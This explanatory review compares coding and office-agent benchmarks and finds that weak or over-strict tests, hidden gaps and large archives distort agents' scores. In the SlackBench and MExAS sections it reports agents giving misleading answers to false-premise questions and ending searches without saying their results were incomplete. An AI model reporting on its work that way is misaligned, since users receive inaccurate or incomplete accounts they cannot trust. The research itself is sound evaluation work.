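The models asked questions much less reliably when asking was optional. In a separate experiment, the team gave each model a mixture of full and short tickets and told it that it could ask if anything was unclear. Claude Sonnet 4 asked questions on 56% of the short tickets and 8% of the full ones. When it was told that questions were critical to success, those figures improved to 82% and 3%. Qwen 3 Coder, which solved about as many ordinary SWE-bench tasks, never asked anything under any instruction. These models are all old now, and the short tickets were vaguer than most naturally vague ones, which ought to have made the missing details easier to notice.

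*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents decide when to ask a human for information. Human annotators planted three to five gaps, such as missing values, ambiguous instructions or contradictions, in each of 300 tasks. Half were software tasks from SWE-bench Pro and half were database queries. One task requires a warning about an outdated function but doesn't give the wording. The agent has a tool for asking a human, but the replies come from another model, which gives the answer if the question addresses a planted gap and otherwise replies "irrelevant question". Agents had three attempts at each task.

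Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 84.7% of the software tasks when it was given all the answers in advance, and 5.3% when it had to ask for them. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from 69.1% to 9.4%, and GPT-5.4 from 67.3% to 1.3%.

The collapse is less surprising given that a task is unsolvable unless the agent finds every gap. On the software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 34.6% of the gaps. An agent that finds each of four gaps with a probability of 0.35, independently of the others, will find all four 1.5% of the time, or about 4% of the time given three attempts. The team also selected tasks that agents almost never solved without asking. The experiment therefore shows that agents miss roughly two thirds of the gaps or more, but not that they would fail nine out of ten ordinary requests.

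The database tasks show why agents can't ask all their questions at the start. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% from the task description alone. Noticing what is missing also seems to be trainable. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, for relevant questions and penalised it for irrelevant ones. The model improved on new tasks of the same kind, and training on database tasks also helped with software tasks and vice versa.

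### When the user adds requirements along the way

Developers often don't have a complete specification that an agent could get by asking. They look at the agent's work and then say what they want changed. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) turns 75 tasks from three coding benchmarks into sessions of this kind. Its simulated user imitates a type common in the logs, the expert who writes short, blunt messages and cares about exact details. The simulated user starts with a vague request, inspects the agent's files and adds requirements one at a time. The original tests then grade the final code.

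Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% of the tasks when it got the full specification in a single message at the outset, and 26.7% in conversation. GPT-5.5 fell from 48.0% to 24.7%. Weaker models lost less, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 hardly changed, from 21.3% to 18.8%. With only 75 tasks and one run of the single-message version, small differences mean little, but the drops for the two best models are large. Conversations also cost 2 to 3.5 times as much.

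The simulated user's awkward personality explains only a small part of this. With a neutral user who handed over the requirements when asked, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each still solved only 29.3% of the tasks. An audit of 287 failed runs found that the agents mostly had the user's requirements. About a third of the causes were technical errors, and another third or so were requirements that the agent had been told and then forgot. In about 12% of cases, the benchmark was at fault because the simulated user never mentioned something that the tests required.

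The three benchmarks differ widely in how much of a model's performance a user's help recovers. The table shows each model's score with a user present divided by its score with all the information supplied at the start.

| Study | How the agent gets the missing information | Share of full-information score |
|---|---|---|
| Vijayvargiya and colleagues | It must ask, and the user knows the full ticket | 54–89% |
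| Raghavendra and colleagues | The user reveals requirements during the work | 51–88% |
| Trinh and colleagues, databases | It decides whether to ask about planted gaps | 6–43% |
| Trinh and colleagues, software | It decides whether to ask about planted gaps | 2–14% |

Agents recover much of their lost performance by asking the user questions when they are forced to ask, but very little when they must first notice that something is missing. Yet the agents in Kim and colleagues' experiment kept 84% to 90% of their scores with no user to ask. The details that developers leave out of everyday requests evidently matter much less than details deliberately removed so that nobody could guess them.

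### Twenty requests in a row

SWE-bench starts every task from code that the project's maintainers have reviewed. In practice, an agent's second request builds on the code it wrote for the first. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tests this with 280 chains of 20 requests, taken from the histories of 140 Python projects. The agent handles each request in a fresh conversation, starting from the code it left after the previous one. Hidden tests check the code after every request, but the agent never sees the results.

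Models wrote these detailed requests from the developers' tests, averaging about 600 words per request. The ten agents, including recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, completed 95% of the requests when given them one at a time. But only 51% of chains ended with code that passed all the tests. That share ranged from 39.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 66.7% for Claude Opus 5.5.

Small failure rates add up over 20 requests. If an agent succeeds on 95% of requests, and each is independent, it will get through all 20 without a failure 36% of the time. The agents completed 39% of chains without a failure. In the rest of the 51%, something went wrong, but the agent had fixed it by the end without being told about it.

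Requests aren't independent, though. After a mistake that nobody had pointed out, the next request was 18 points more likely to fail. Some of that is because hard requests tend to come together, but the same requests failed 9 to 19 points less often when the agent started from the developers' code instead of its own. The cause is the undetected mistakes rather than machine-written code in general. When the agent's earlier work had passed its tests, every model did nearly as well building on it as on human code, with a difference of less than four points.

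Agents are poor at finding these mistakes themselves. When Cuadron and Gupta asked models to judge whether a finished change was correct, the models were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Telling agents once that verification had failed and giving them one chance at repair raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%, though the repairs sometimes broke other things.

This tests agents working without supervision. The developers in the logs supervise their agents, and their objections, on about half of all prompts, serve the same purpose as that message, usually with more detail. A benchmark score for single tasks on clean code is likely to be most misleading for a company that queues up a week of requests and checks the results only at the end.

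### Do developers notice benchmark gains?

If users correct so much along the way, a model's benchmark score may be a poor guide to how satisfied they are at the end. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2026) investigated this on OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. The platform randomly assigned sessions to different models and invited users to rate the work out of five stars. About 15,000 people took part across 36,000 sessions, but they rated only around 5% of them. The researchers sorted the rated sessions by type of task, then compared the differences between models' ratings with the differences between their scores on seven benchmarks for similar tasks.

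When Claude Sonnet 4 replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet, user ratings and benchmark scores moved roughly together, with a correlation of 0.66 across the seven types of task. For fixing problems in existing code, ratings rose by 15.7% and the SWE-bench score by 12.4%. Between Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.18). GPT-5 was ahead on six of the seven benchmarks, but users rated it lower on four of the seven types of task. The gap was widest for writing code from scratch, where GPT-5 scored 19.0% higher on the benchmark but was rated 17.9% lower by users. On vague tickets, it scored 15.8% higher on the benchmark, Ambig-SWE, but was rated 6.1% lower.

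Neither correlation is strong evidence. With seven data points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant at the usual threshold, and some task types had as few as 35 ratings. There is stronger evidence that users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 overall. Its ratings were 7.8% higher than GPT-5's, a statistically significant difference, and users of GPT-5 sent 32% fewer messages and saved their code to the shared repository less often.

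Ratings also measure something different from hidden tests. They can reflect speed, tone and how much effort the user had to put in, and frustrated users who give up may not leave a rating. The average rating in this study was 4.07 out of five stars. Results were similarly favourable in the logs that Baumann and colleagues collected, where an AI judge scored 87.5% of sessions at 50 or more out of 100 for success. Yet only 59% of the code that agents wrote in those sessions ended up in the developers' commits.

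## Can the record of a resolved ticket grade new work?

SWE-bench only runs the tests that came with the original fix, whereas developers who discard an agent's code have usually read it first. Whoever wrote those tests wanted to confirm that one particular change worked, and had usually settled its details with the maintainers in discussions the agent can't see. An agent can therefore fail with a correct change or pass with a faulty one that the tests don't catch.

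In the pylint task about type hints, the hidden tests call a new function by the name "get_annotation". An agent that draws the type hints perfectly but gives its function another name fails before any test checks a diagram. In the sympy task, the tests cover all three tickets that the fix closed. OpenAI found that models often fixed the problem in the one ticket they saw but failed the tests for the other two.

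Comparing an agent's code with the accepted fix line by line would be a worse method than running tests. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 45 of 177 correct changes differed from the developers' versions, some of them in a different part of the program. The paper also shows that tests were a problem before language models. Earlier repair programs generated many candidate changes and kept whichever passed. When researchers reran the archived results, they found changes that passed while breaking other functions. In one set-up for the programming language PHP, the altered PHP interpreter was itself used to help judge the results of its tests.

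### Would a maintainer accept the change?

The most direct check on the tests is *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. Four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and the testing tool pytest, reviewed 296 AI-written changes, 265 of which had passed the hidden tests. The changes covered 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks and came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know who or what had written each change, and they had to accept it or request revisions as they would in their normal work. METR told them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

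Maintainers are inconsistent reviewers, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were on average 24.2 points below the test scores, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

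The 68% comes from only 47 changes, so the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, and that uncertainty alone would allow a gap of about 15 to 29 points. Maintainers may also have recognised code that is now part of their own project, which would raise the 68% and exaggerate the gap. The gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest, but Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the variation may come from differences between reviewers rather than projects.

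The maintainers' objections ranged from untidy code to breaking other parts of the program or failing to fix the problem at all. Only the more serious faults show that the tests missed a malfunction. When a maintainer objects to style, the bug may still be fixed, but a reader who takes a score of 60% to mean that 60% of tickets are finished will be misled. METR converted both sets of results into time horizons, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes successfully half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. Both figures are rough because most SWE-bench tasks fall within a narrow range of lengths.

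The agents had no chance to revise their work, whereas a human contributor would normally get comments and try again. METR therefore does not claim that the models could not produce acceptable code, and it expects that better instructions would remove many of the objections.

METR's earlier *Research Update* of August 2025 estimated how much work such changes still need. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff reviewed 15 of its changes, four of which had passed the tests, and considered none ready to merge. Of those four, one had a fault in its core functionality, three had poor documentation, and all lacked adequate tests of their own. The staff estimated that these four would take an average of 26 minutes each to fix, compared with the 1.3 hours that the maintainers had needed per task. The estimates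 are rough, and both projects are unusually strict about documentation and tests.

### Faulty code that passes

Some code that passes the tests doesn't work. One SWE-bench task is to fix a function in seaborn, a Python charting library, that mishandles missing values when fitting a curve to pairs of numbers. Zhu and colleagues point out that the hidden test covers only pairs with both numbers missing, and that an incorrect change by an IBM agent passed it.

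In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for such gaps across all of SWE-bench Verified. They had GPT-5 write tests for code near the accepted fix that the original tests did not run. GPT-5 then wrote deliberately faulty fixes that still passed, and more tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 passing changes from 30 leading agents. The agents' scores fell by 10.6 to 18.4 points, or 14.6 on average, and the top agent dropped from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth. An earlier effort, UTBoost, had lowered the same agents' scores by only 0.7 points on average, so the number of faults found depends heavily on how thoroughly researchers look for them.

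The answer also depends on what counts as a fault. One Django ticket proposed a new way of passing a database password to another program. The accepted fix also converts the password to text, and one of the new tests supplies a password that isn't text, such as a whole number. 25 changes that omit the conversion fail that test. Yu's team considers them wrong, but a maintainer who had never seen a numeric password might not.

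Tests written with the accepted fix in view can easily copy its quirks. Yu and colleagues inspected their tests by hand, found this problem in 53 of the 500 tasks, and corrected those tests. When they left those tasks out instead, the average fall in scores shrank from 14.6 points to 11.2. They counted only the affected tasks, so we can't tell from this figure how many of the 2,184 rejected changes were correct.

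Other estimates are lower. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual review of 251 changes written by an early GPT-4 agent, 12.75% of which were wrong but passed, and a study of three agents on SWE-bench Verified that put the share at 7.8%. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the same share, 7.6%, among 805 passing attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol. Its method stays closer to the user's request. One AI agent compares each passing change with the request, writes a test for any requirement the change seems to violate, and checks that the accepted fix passes that test. A second agent discards tests for anything the user didn't request. On SWE-bench Pro, where tasks are longer and have more requirements to miss, the same method rejected 29.2% of 751 passing attempts.

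### Correct code that fails

OpenAI looked for the opposite error in February 2026. It had at least six software engineers review each of the 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a particular way of writing the fix, as with "get_annotation". In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the ticket did not mention, as in the sympy example. The 59.4% applies only to these tasks, which were hard for o3. If none of the other 362 tasks has a serious fault, the total is 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark.

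When OpenAI published these results, it recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. It withdrew the recommendation in July, after its audit found that about 30% of the benchmark's public tasks were broken. OpenAI sorted the faults into four types, three of which mainly make scores too low.

| Fault | What goes wrong | Likely effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests require details that the request leaves open | Too low |
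| Underspecified request | The request omits something that the tests check and that nobody could reasonably infer | Too low |
| Misleading request | The request points towards behaviour that the tests contradict | Too low |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests check only part of what the user asked for | Too high |

The audit began with an automated filter that examined each task's request, its tests and some model attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. AI agents investigated each task inside its code repository, and a researcher who read their summaries judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers examined each task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. The two reviews disagreed most about low-coverage tests, which were the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks according to the engineers and 4.1%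 according to the agents. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter let through, so the true number of broken tasks could be higher.

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, tried to detect overly strict tests without engineers. They gave two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the text of each request and its tests, and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They counted a task as overspecified only if both models answered that some correct fix would fail. On tasks that people had already examined, this method caught 89% of the overspecified ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 23% of the full SWE-bench Verified benchmark and 35% of the full SWE-bench Pro. The 30 best agents on SWE-bench Verified solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the rest.

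Flagged tasks might simply be harder, so Aggarwal and Hu also had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the offending tests and regraded 2,186 changes that had failed them. Of these, 61% passed. In one example, a user asked for pylint to stop storing data in its own folder in the home directory and to follow a common standard, which the user described as putting such files in "~/.local/share". The hidden test requires a different folder, the one for temporary cache files. All 30 agents failed the original test and passed the loosened one.

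Some of these changes may be wrong in ways that the loosened tests no longer detect. The loosened pylint test would also accept an unsuitable folder such as "/tmp/pylint". As a control, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude loosen tests on tasks that neither model had flagged, and 29% of the changes that had failed those tests then passed. They therefore treat their correction as an upper limit. If every newly passing change were correct, each of the 30 agents would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, or 6.6 to 12 percentage points.

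METR's maintainers found far fewer correct changes among the failures. They reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, across 27 tasks, and would have merged a change on only one task. By contrast, the 1,331 changes that passed the loosened tests were about a third of the 30 agents' failures. METR's sample was small, and its models were mostly weaker than those Aggarwal and Hu studied, so more of the METR models' failures were probably genuine. The maintainers also applied a higher standard. They rejected almost a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had merged, so they would presumably have rejected some working AI code too.

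### Which error is larger?

Whether a benchmark score is too high or too low depends on the two error rates and on the score itself. Suppose 10% of passing changes are faulty, 20% of failing changes are correct, and three agents attempt the same 100 tasks.

| Agent | Passes the tests | Faulty passes | Correct failures | Actually correct | Error in the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 40 | 4 | 12 | 48 | 8 too low |
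| Middling | 70 | 7 | 6 | 69 | 1 too high |
| Strong | 90 | 9 | 2 | 83 | 7 too high |

In general, if s is the score, a the share of passes that are faulty, and b the share of failures that are correct, then

score − true success rate = s × a − (1 − s) × b.

The middling agent's score is almost exactly right, but only because 13 wrong verdicts nearly cancel out. The tests also exaggerate the difference between the weak and strong agents. Their scores differ by 50 points, but the real difference is 35.

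b probably rises as agents improve, because broken tasks make up a growing share of the tasks they still fail. Aggarwal and Hu flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 agents solved, but only 5% of those that at least 90% solved. If half of the strong agent's ten failures were actually correct, its score would be 4 points too high instead of 7.

Twenty-two agents appear with the same original scores in both the SWE-ABS results and those of Aggarwal and Hu, so both corrections can be applied to them. The table shows TRAE, which has the highest original score of the 22, and OpenHands, whose score changes least. TRAE is a coding agent from ByteDance, which ran it here on its own Doubao model. OpenHands ran on GPT-5.

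| SWE-bench Verified, out of 500 tasks | TRAE | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the original tests | 394 | 359 |
| Passes that the SWE-ABS tests reject | −83 | −53 |
| Failures that pass the loosened tests | +45 | +50 |
| After both corrections | 356 | 356 |

Both totals are now 356, so TRAE's lead of 35 tasks disappears. Neither total is a true count, since the stronger tests may reject some correct changes and the loosened tests may accept some faulty ones. But the comparison shows that a seven-point lead on this benchmark can come entirely from the tests used for grading.

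On these figures, both original scores were too high. But if the share of faulty passes for TRAE was the 7.6% that Yao and colleagues found for GPT-5.6 Sol, only about 30 of TRAE's passes were faulty. That is fewer than the 45 passes it would gain, so its original score would be 3 points too low.

### Tests written for the purpose

As a remedy, OpenAI proposes that experienced developers write new tasks to test models, instead of collecting tasks from old tickets. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of this kind from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote 150 tasks and spent more than 40 hours on each. Every maintainer tried to pass the tests with a deliberately bad solution, and also wrote a valid solution unlike the intended one to check that it passed. For complex tasks, an AI model adapts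 the tests to the names and error messages that the agent chose. The maintainers also set conditions that a change must meet before they would merge it, such as leaving unrelated files alone.

Cognition reports that faulty solutions pass 81% less often than on SWE-bench Pro, although this is the company's own analysis and it has a product to sell. The grading can still fail code that works. In one task, the agent had to route all of a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of each long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was identical, but the change failed because the direct printing could cause trouble if somebody later altered the function. A maintainer might well object to that in review, but would then ask for a revision, which the agent had no chance to make. Failing any such mandatory condition reduces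 the task's score to zero, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

Writing tests from scratch doesn't guarantee that they are thorough either. DeepSWE is another benchmark with newly written tasks and tests, and its builders wanted to avoid the weak tests that come with old fixes. Yet Yao and colleagues rejected 43.5% of the 2,848 passing attempts they examined, a far higher share than on SWE-bench Verified. Their AI reviewers may have been too strict. When the team tried a cheaper version of the method that reuses a test found for one attempt on all the others, only about half of its rejections agreed with the full review.

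Human graders can recognise a good solution that nobody anticipated, and OpenAI recommends them despite the expense. But they are inconsistent, as METR's maintainers were about their own projects' code and lawyers are when they sort documents for a lawsuit. A benchmark that relies on them needs several reviewers for each answer, or at least a measure of how often they disagree.

Commissioned tasks also lose some of the realism that made old tickets attractive. A developer who writes a task for a benchmark already has a solution in mind and believes the task is worth doing. FrontierCode keeps its requests to about a third the length of SWE-bench Pro's and bases some tasks on a series of related changes instead of a single fix. But a project's real queue also includes duplicates, stale reports and features the maintainers don't want, and task writers have to add these on purpose and guess how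 common they should be.

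## Can agents find the evidence and the task in an unsorted archive?

A benchmark of office work can give an agent the one or two files a task needs, or a whole archive to search. *GDPval*, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), takes the first approach. Experienced professionals turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks across 44 occupations. Other professionals then compared models' work with a human expert's, without being told which was which. The 220 published tasks came with 1.92 reference files on average, and at least half came with one file or none. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, matched or beat the human work in 47.6% of comparisons.

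The requests also contained guidance, such as where to find particular data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. To test the effect of this guidance, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average. Graders rated GPT-5's work lower on the shortened requests because the model struggled to work out the missing context. The experiment covered only GPT-5, which is now an old model, and some of the drop may have come from the missing formatting instructions. The model was also still given the right files.

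Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *JobBench*, object that GDPval tests a reporter on editing an article after somebody else has assembled the sources. Their reporter task requires checking several years of water-quality data against official guidance. The best of 36 agent set-ups scored 45.9% on JobBench, while GDPval scores had passed 70%. We can't tell from this gap how much sorting the sources matters, because the tasks and grading also differ. JobBench gives no credit for a chain of reasoning unless every step is right. Its tasks also average only 3.9 files each, far fewer than an archive would hold.

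### The same questions with and without the archive

For *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) created an imaginary investment firm's "data room" (a folder of credit memos, committee minutes, mandates and market notices) and wrote 41 questions about it. Six models answered each question three times with only the relevant documents and three times with the whole folder. All six scored lower with the whole folder, by 4.1 to 17.8 percentage points. The losses were small on questions that needed two linked look-ups and mostly larger on those that needed three or four.

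The smallest of these losses, GPT-5.6 Sol's, is five answers out of 123, which could easily be chance. Sánchez also used an automatic grader that checked whether a response contained the expected answer, and found in a later audit that several of the study's conclusions depended on that choice. Part of the loss comes from a limit on searching. Claude Fable 5 reached that limit on 55% of its attempts with the whole folder and then had to answer from what it had found. It was right on 72% of those attempts, compared with 87% when it stopped searching on its own, though harder questions presumably took more searches.

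*OfficeQA Pro* (Opsahl-Ong, Singhvi and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test that uses real documents, the bulletins that the US Treasury has published since 1939. The corpus has 89,000 pages and more than 26 million numbers, and many of the older issues are scans. The 133 questions require exact figures, often calculated from several issues. Given the whole corpus as PDF files, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 48.1% correctly, GPT-5.4 36.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 18.1%. When the models were given the right pages, their scores rose to 60.9%, 54.9% and 39.1%.

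Converting the scanned pages into text also helped. Databricks, the company behind the benchmark, sells software that does this. The conversion raised GPT-5.4's score by 20.3 points, slightly more than the 18.8 points it gained from being given the right pages. Doing both added only 29.3 points, so the benefits overlap, presumably because an agent can't search a scan that it can't read. Even with the right pages as clean text, the best agent got a third of the questions wrong, mostly by rounding too early or choosing the wrong formula.

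People also lose accuracy when they have to search an archive. Three people who had helped write questions for the benchmark tried 30 questions from a larger set that includes easier ones. They answered 51.1% correctly when given the right pages and 34.6% when given the whole corpus. The three agents averaged 71.1% and 50.0% on the same questions. Both groups lost about 30% of their score, so results on pre-selected pages would overstate how well either group works from the full corpus by a similar proportion. The people searched the corpus first and saw the right pages later, so practice may have exaggerated their drop.

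The gap can be far larger when an agent has poor search tools. In *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of hard research questions when it had all the evidence, but only 14.6% when it had to find it with a standard keyword-ranking method.

| Test | Right material supplied | Whole archive | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data room, six models | 83–89% | 67–80% | 4–18 |
| OfficeQA Pro as PDFs, three models | 39–61% | 18–48% | 13–21 |
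| OfficeQA Pro as clean text, three models | 47–67% | 29–56% | 9–17 |
| 30 OfficeQA questions as PDFs, three people | 51% | 35% | 17 |
| BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-4.1 | 93% | 15% | 79 |

### Finding every matching document

An agent that needs one figure can stop when it finds it, but some tasks require every relevant document, such as finding all court opinions that cite a certain case or reviewing documents for a lawsuit. Zhang, Roth and Wolfson (2026), in *MExAS*, tested this kind of search on ten collections of 4,676 to 290,956 documents from fact-checking, programming, law and medicine. One task is to list every medical paper that reports a particular reaction to a drug, such as kidney injury. Between 3.7% and 8.4% of the documents in a collection match the query. The team drew ten random halves of each collection, which gave 100 query-corpus pairs. These pairs overlap heavily, so they are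 much weaker evidence than 100 separate tasks would be.

The main measure is F1, which combines precision and recall in a single number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 stays close to the lower of the two. An agent that returned only correct documents but missed nine out of ten would have an F1 of 18%, although the ordinary average of its precision and recall is 55%. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best F1, at 64.4%. (Its precision and recall in the table would give 69.9%, but the team calculated F1 for each run and then averaged.)

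| Agent | Precision | Recall | Text processed, relative to the corpus | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60.9% | 81.9% | 2.56 times | $317 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.0% | 69.6% | 0.08 times | $173 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 64.9% | 62.8% | 0.06 times | $36 |
| GPT-6 Luna, made to read everything | 43.5% | 80.8% | 1.61 times | $29 |

The last row shows results for a simple program that runs a cheap model on every document. It found almost as many matches as Claude Opus 5.5 for less than a tenth of the cost, and many more than GPT-6.1 Sol, which cost slightly more than the program. However, more than half of what the program returned was wrong. Zhang and colleagues suggest having a stronger model check its results, which should still be much cheaper than running Claude Opus 5.5 on the whole collection.

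The two GPT models read a small sample of the documents, wrote rules to pick out likely matches, and ran those rules over the rest. In the largest collection, where the task was to find statements contradicted by an accompanying passage, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote rules about negations, numbers and dates. It never saw 98.9% of the documents and found 17.7% of the contradictions. Claude Opus 5.5 divided the same collection into 179 parts, had copies of a smaller model read them, and found 79.7%.

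To test reading ability, the team gave each agent 100 documents per task, half of which matched. F1 was between 92.9% and 94.0%, about 30 points above the best result on the full task. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of this difference to the difficulty of searching, but the smaller share of matching documents in the full task could alone produce a drop of that size. An agent with 93% precision and recall on the balanced sample wrongly accepts 7% of the documents that don't match. If only 5% of documents match, the same error rates give a precision of 41% and an F1 of 57%, even if the agent reads every document.

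Recall doesn't depend on prevalence in this way, so it is better evidence. The two GPT models found 80% and 84% of the matches in a tenth of each collection, but only 48% and 53% in the full collections. Recall for Claude Opus 5.5, which assigned most of the reading to other models, fell only from 84% to 81%.

### Questions about a team's messages

Each document in MExAS is a separate item with a clear test for relevance, but in a team's messages, the answer to a question may be spread over several conversations, some of them out of date. For *SlackBench*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) built such an archive in Slack, a workplace messaging service, where people acting as project leads and AI agents acting as research assistants carried out real research projects. The archive has about 3,000 messages in 15 channels, linked to 14 code repositories and nine shared documents. People wrote 35%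 of the messages and substantially rewrote another 35%. The archive is a re-enactment and probably tidier than those of most workplaces, but for most of the tasks, nobody arranged the messages around the questions.

The 140 tasks are of four types. In 58 search tasks, the agent has to find a specific fact. Another 48 are no-action tasks, which have no valid answer because the information doesn't exist, the question rests on a false premise, or the answer lies outside the period the user specified. To score on these, the agent must decline and give the right reason. Fourteen tasks require a summary for some purpose, such as a recommendation letter for an assistant. For the remaining 20, the team planted a pattern of behaviour in the archive, and the agent has to identify, for example, who is leaving the work to others.

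The table shows success rates for three researchers who had not helped build the benchmark and for six of the 33 agents. The overall score weights each type equally.

| | Search | No valid answer | Summaries | Behaviour | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers, AI tools allowed | 91% | 90% | 82% | 75% | 84.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 71% | 90% | 77% | 83% | 80% |
| Muse Wonder | 81% | 63% | 71% | 80% | 74% |
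| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72% | 75% | 70% | 73% | 73% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62% | 54% | 66% | 60% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53% | 21% | 51% | 42% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51% | 22% | 40% | 37% | 37% |

The researchers could use tools such as Claude Code, so their 84.5% measures people working with AI. There were only three researchers, so their average is also uncertain (95% interval 77.0% to 92.0%), and the best agent's score falls within that range. Gemini 4 Argon matched the researchers on questions with no valid answer and scored higher on behaviour. It trailed them by 20 points on plain search, which most resembles everyday use of an archive.

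The GPT models most often answered as if a false premise were true. When asked whether a problem with one service had been solved, GPT-6.1 Sol began with "Yes" and mentioned only at the end that its answer concerned a different service. Someone who read only the first line would believe that the problem had existed. GPT-6 Astra gave answers of this kind on 25% of the tasks without a valid answer, compared with 8% for Claude Opus 5.5.

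### When nobody points to the slow code

Software benchmarks can shorten the search without removing any files. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) audits three benchmarks in which agents make existing programs run faster. The benchmarks often reveal which part of the code to improve or supply a test that exercises it. An engineer usually has to work out which operation is worth changing from dashboards, traces of individual requests, or profiles that record where a program spends its time.

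With that help, at least one of ten public agents made the program as fast as the human expert had on 384 of the 450 audited tasks where the recorded human improvement still held up. Taking the best of ten attempts is a generous measure. The criticism describes the job accurately, but the audit did not test agents that had to find the slow code themselves, so nobody can tell how much the help raises scores. The answer keys were also unreliable. When the team reran the human improvements on four types of machine, only 461 of 740 met the benchmarks' own rules every time.

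The archive tests make the task easier for agents in another way, since each one comes with a question. None of these benchmarks tests whether an agent would notice, without being asked, that two colleagues were running the same experiment, as a member of the SlackBench team might.

### Not finding, not recognising, or stopping too soon

An agent that gives a wrong answer from an archive may never have opened the relevant document, may have opened it without recognising its relevance, or may have stopped at a plausible answer before reaching better evidence. Researchers can use records of what the agent opened and wrote to distinguish these failures, since the final score doesn't show which one occurred.

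Zhang and colleagues checked which documents each agent had seen by looking for their text in the output of its tools. On three of the ten tasks, between 84% and 98% of the matches that the GPT models missed had never appeared in that output. When most of a matching document had appeared, the agents returned it 91% of the time. The 91% somewhat overstates how well the agents recognize a match, because an agent is more likely to open documents that it already suspects are matches.

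The agents had access to all the unread documents but stopped reading. In 184 of 200 runs, the GPT models' final message did not acknowledge that the search was incomplete, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 said its results might be incomplete in 72 of 100 runs. The evidence suggests that the GPT models missed matches much more because they stopped too soon than because they read poorly. The cheap program's results support this, since its weaker model found more matches only because it had to look at every document.

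In OfficeQA Pro, agents searching for a single figure also tended to accept the first plausible number, even when their instructions said to use the latest. The Treasury often revises its statistics in later bulletins, so that number could be out of date. Making agents check for revisions often led to repeated searches that filled their working memory, and they then lost track of figures they had already confirmed. In SlackBench, an agent looking for the last meeting between two colleagues found one, checked the nearby messages, and missed a later meeting in another channel.

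Agents sometimes fail to recognize relevant evidence. In one set of searches for drug reactions, Claude Opus 5.5 missed 232 papers. Of these, 196 had passed its keyword filter, but the smaller model that read them rated them too low. Li and colleagues describe an agent that had to say who on the team was reluctant to take on work. It searched for words like those in the question, found none, and declined to answer, although one person had been turning down tasks and missing deadlines for some time. More searching would not have helped, because the agent couldn't recognize signs of reluctance in a chat.

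Not knowing where to look matters most when the search tools are weak, as when GPT-4.1 used keyword search. Better access can help a lot. When Li and colleagues let agents read the exported messages as ordinary files instead of through Slack's search functions, GPT-5.5 rose from 46% to 60%, while Claude Opus 5.5 gained only one point.

### Have newer models narrowed the difference?

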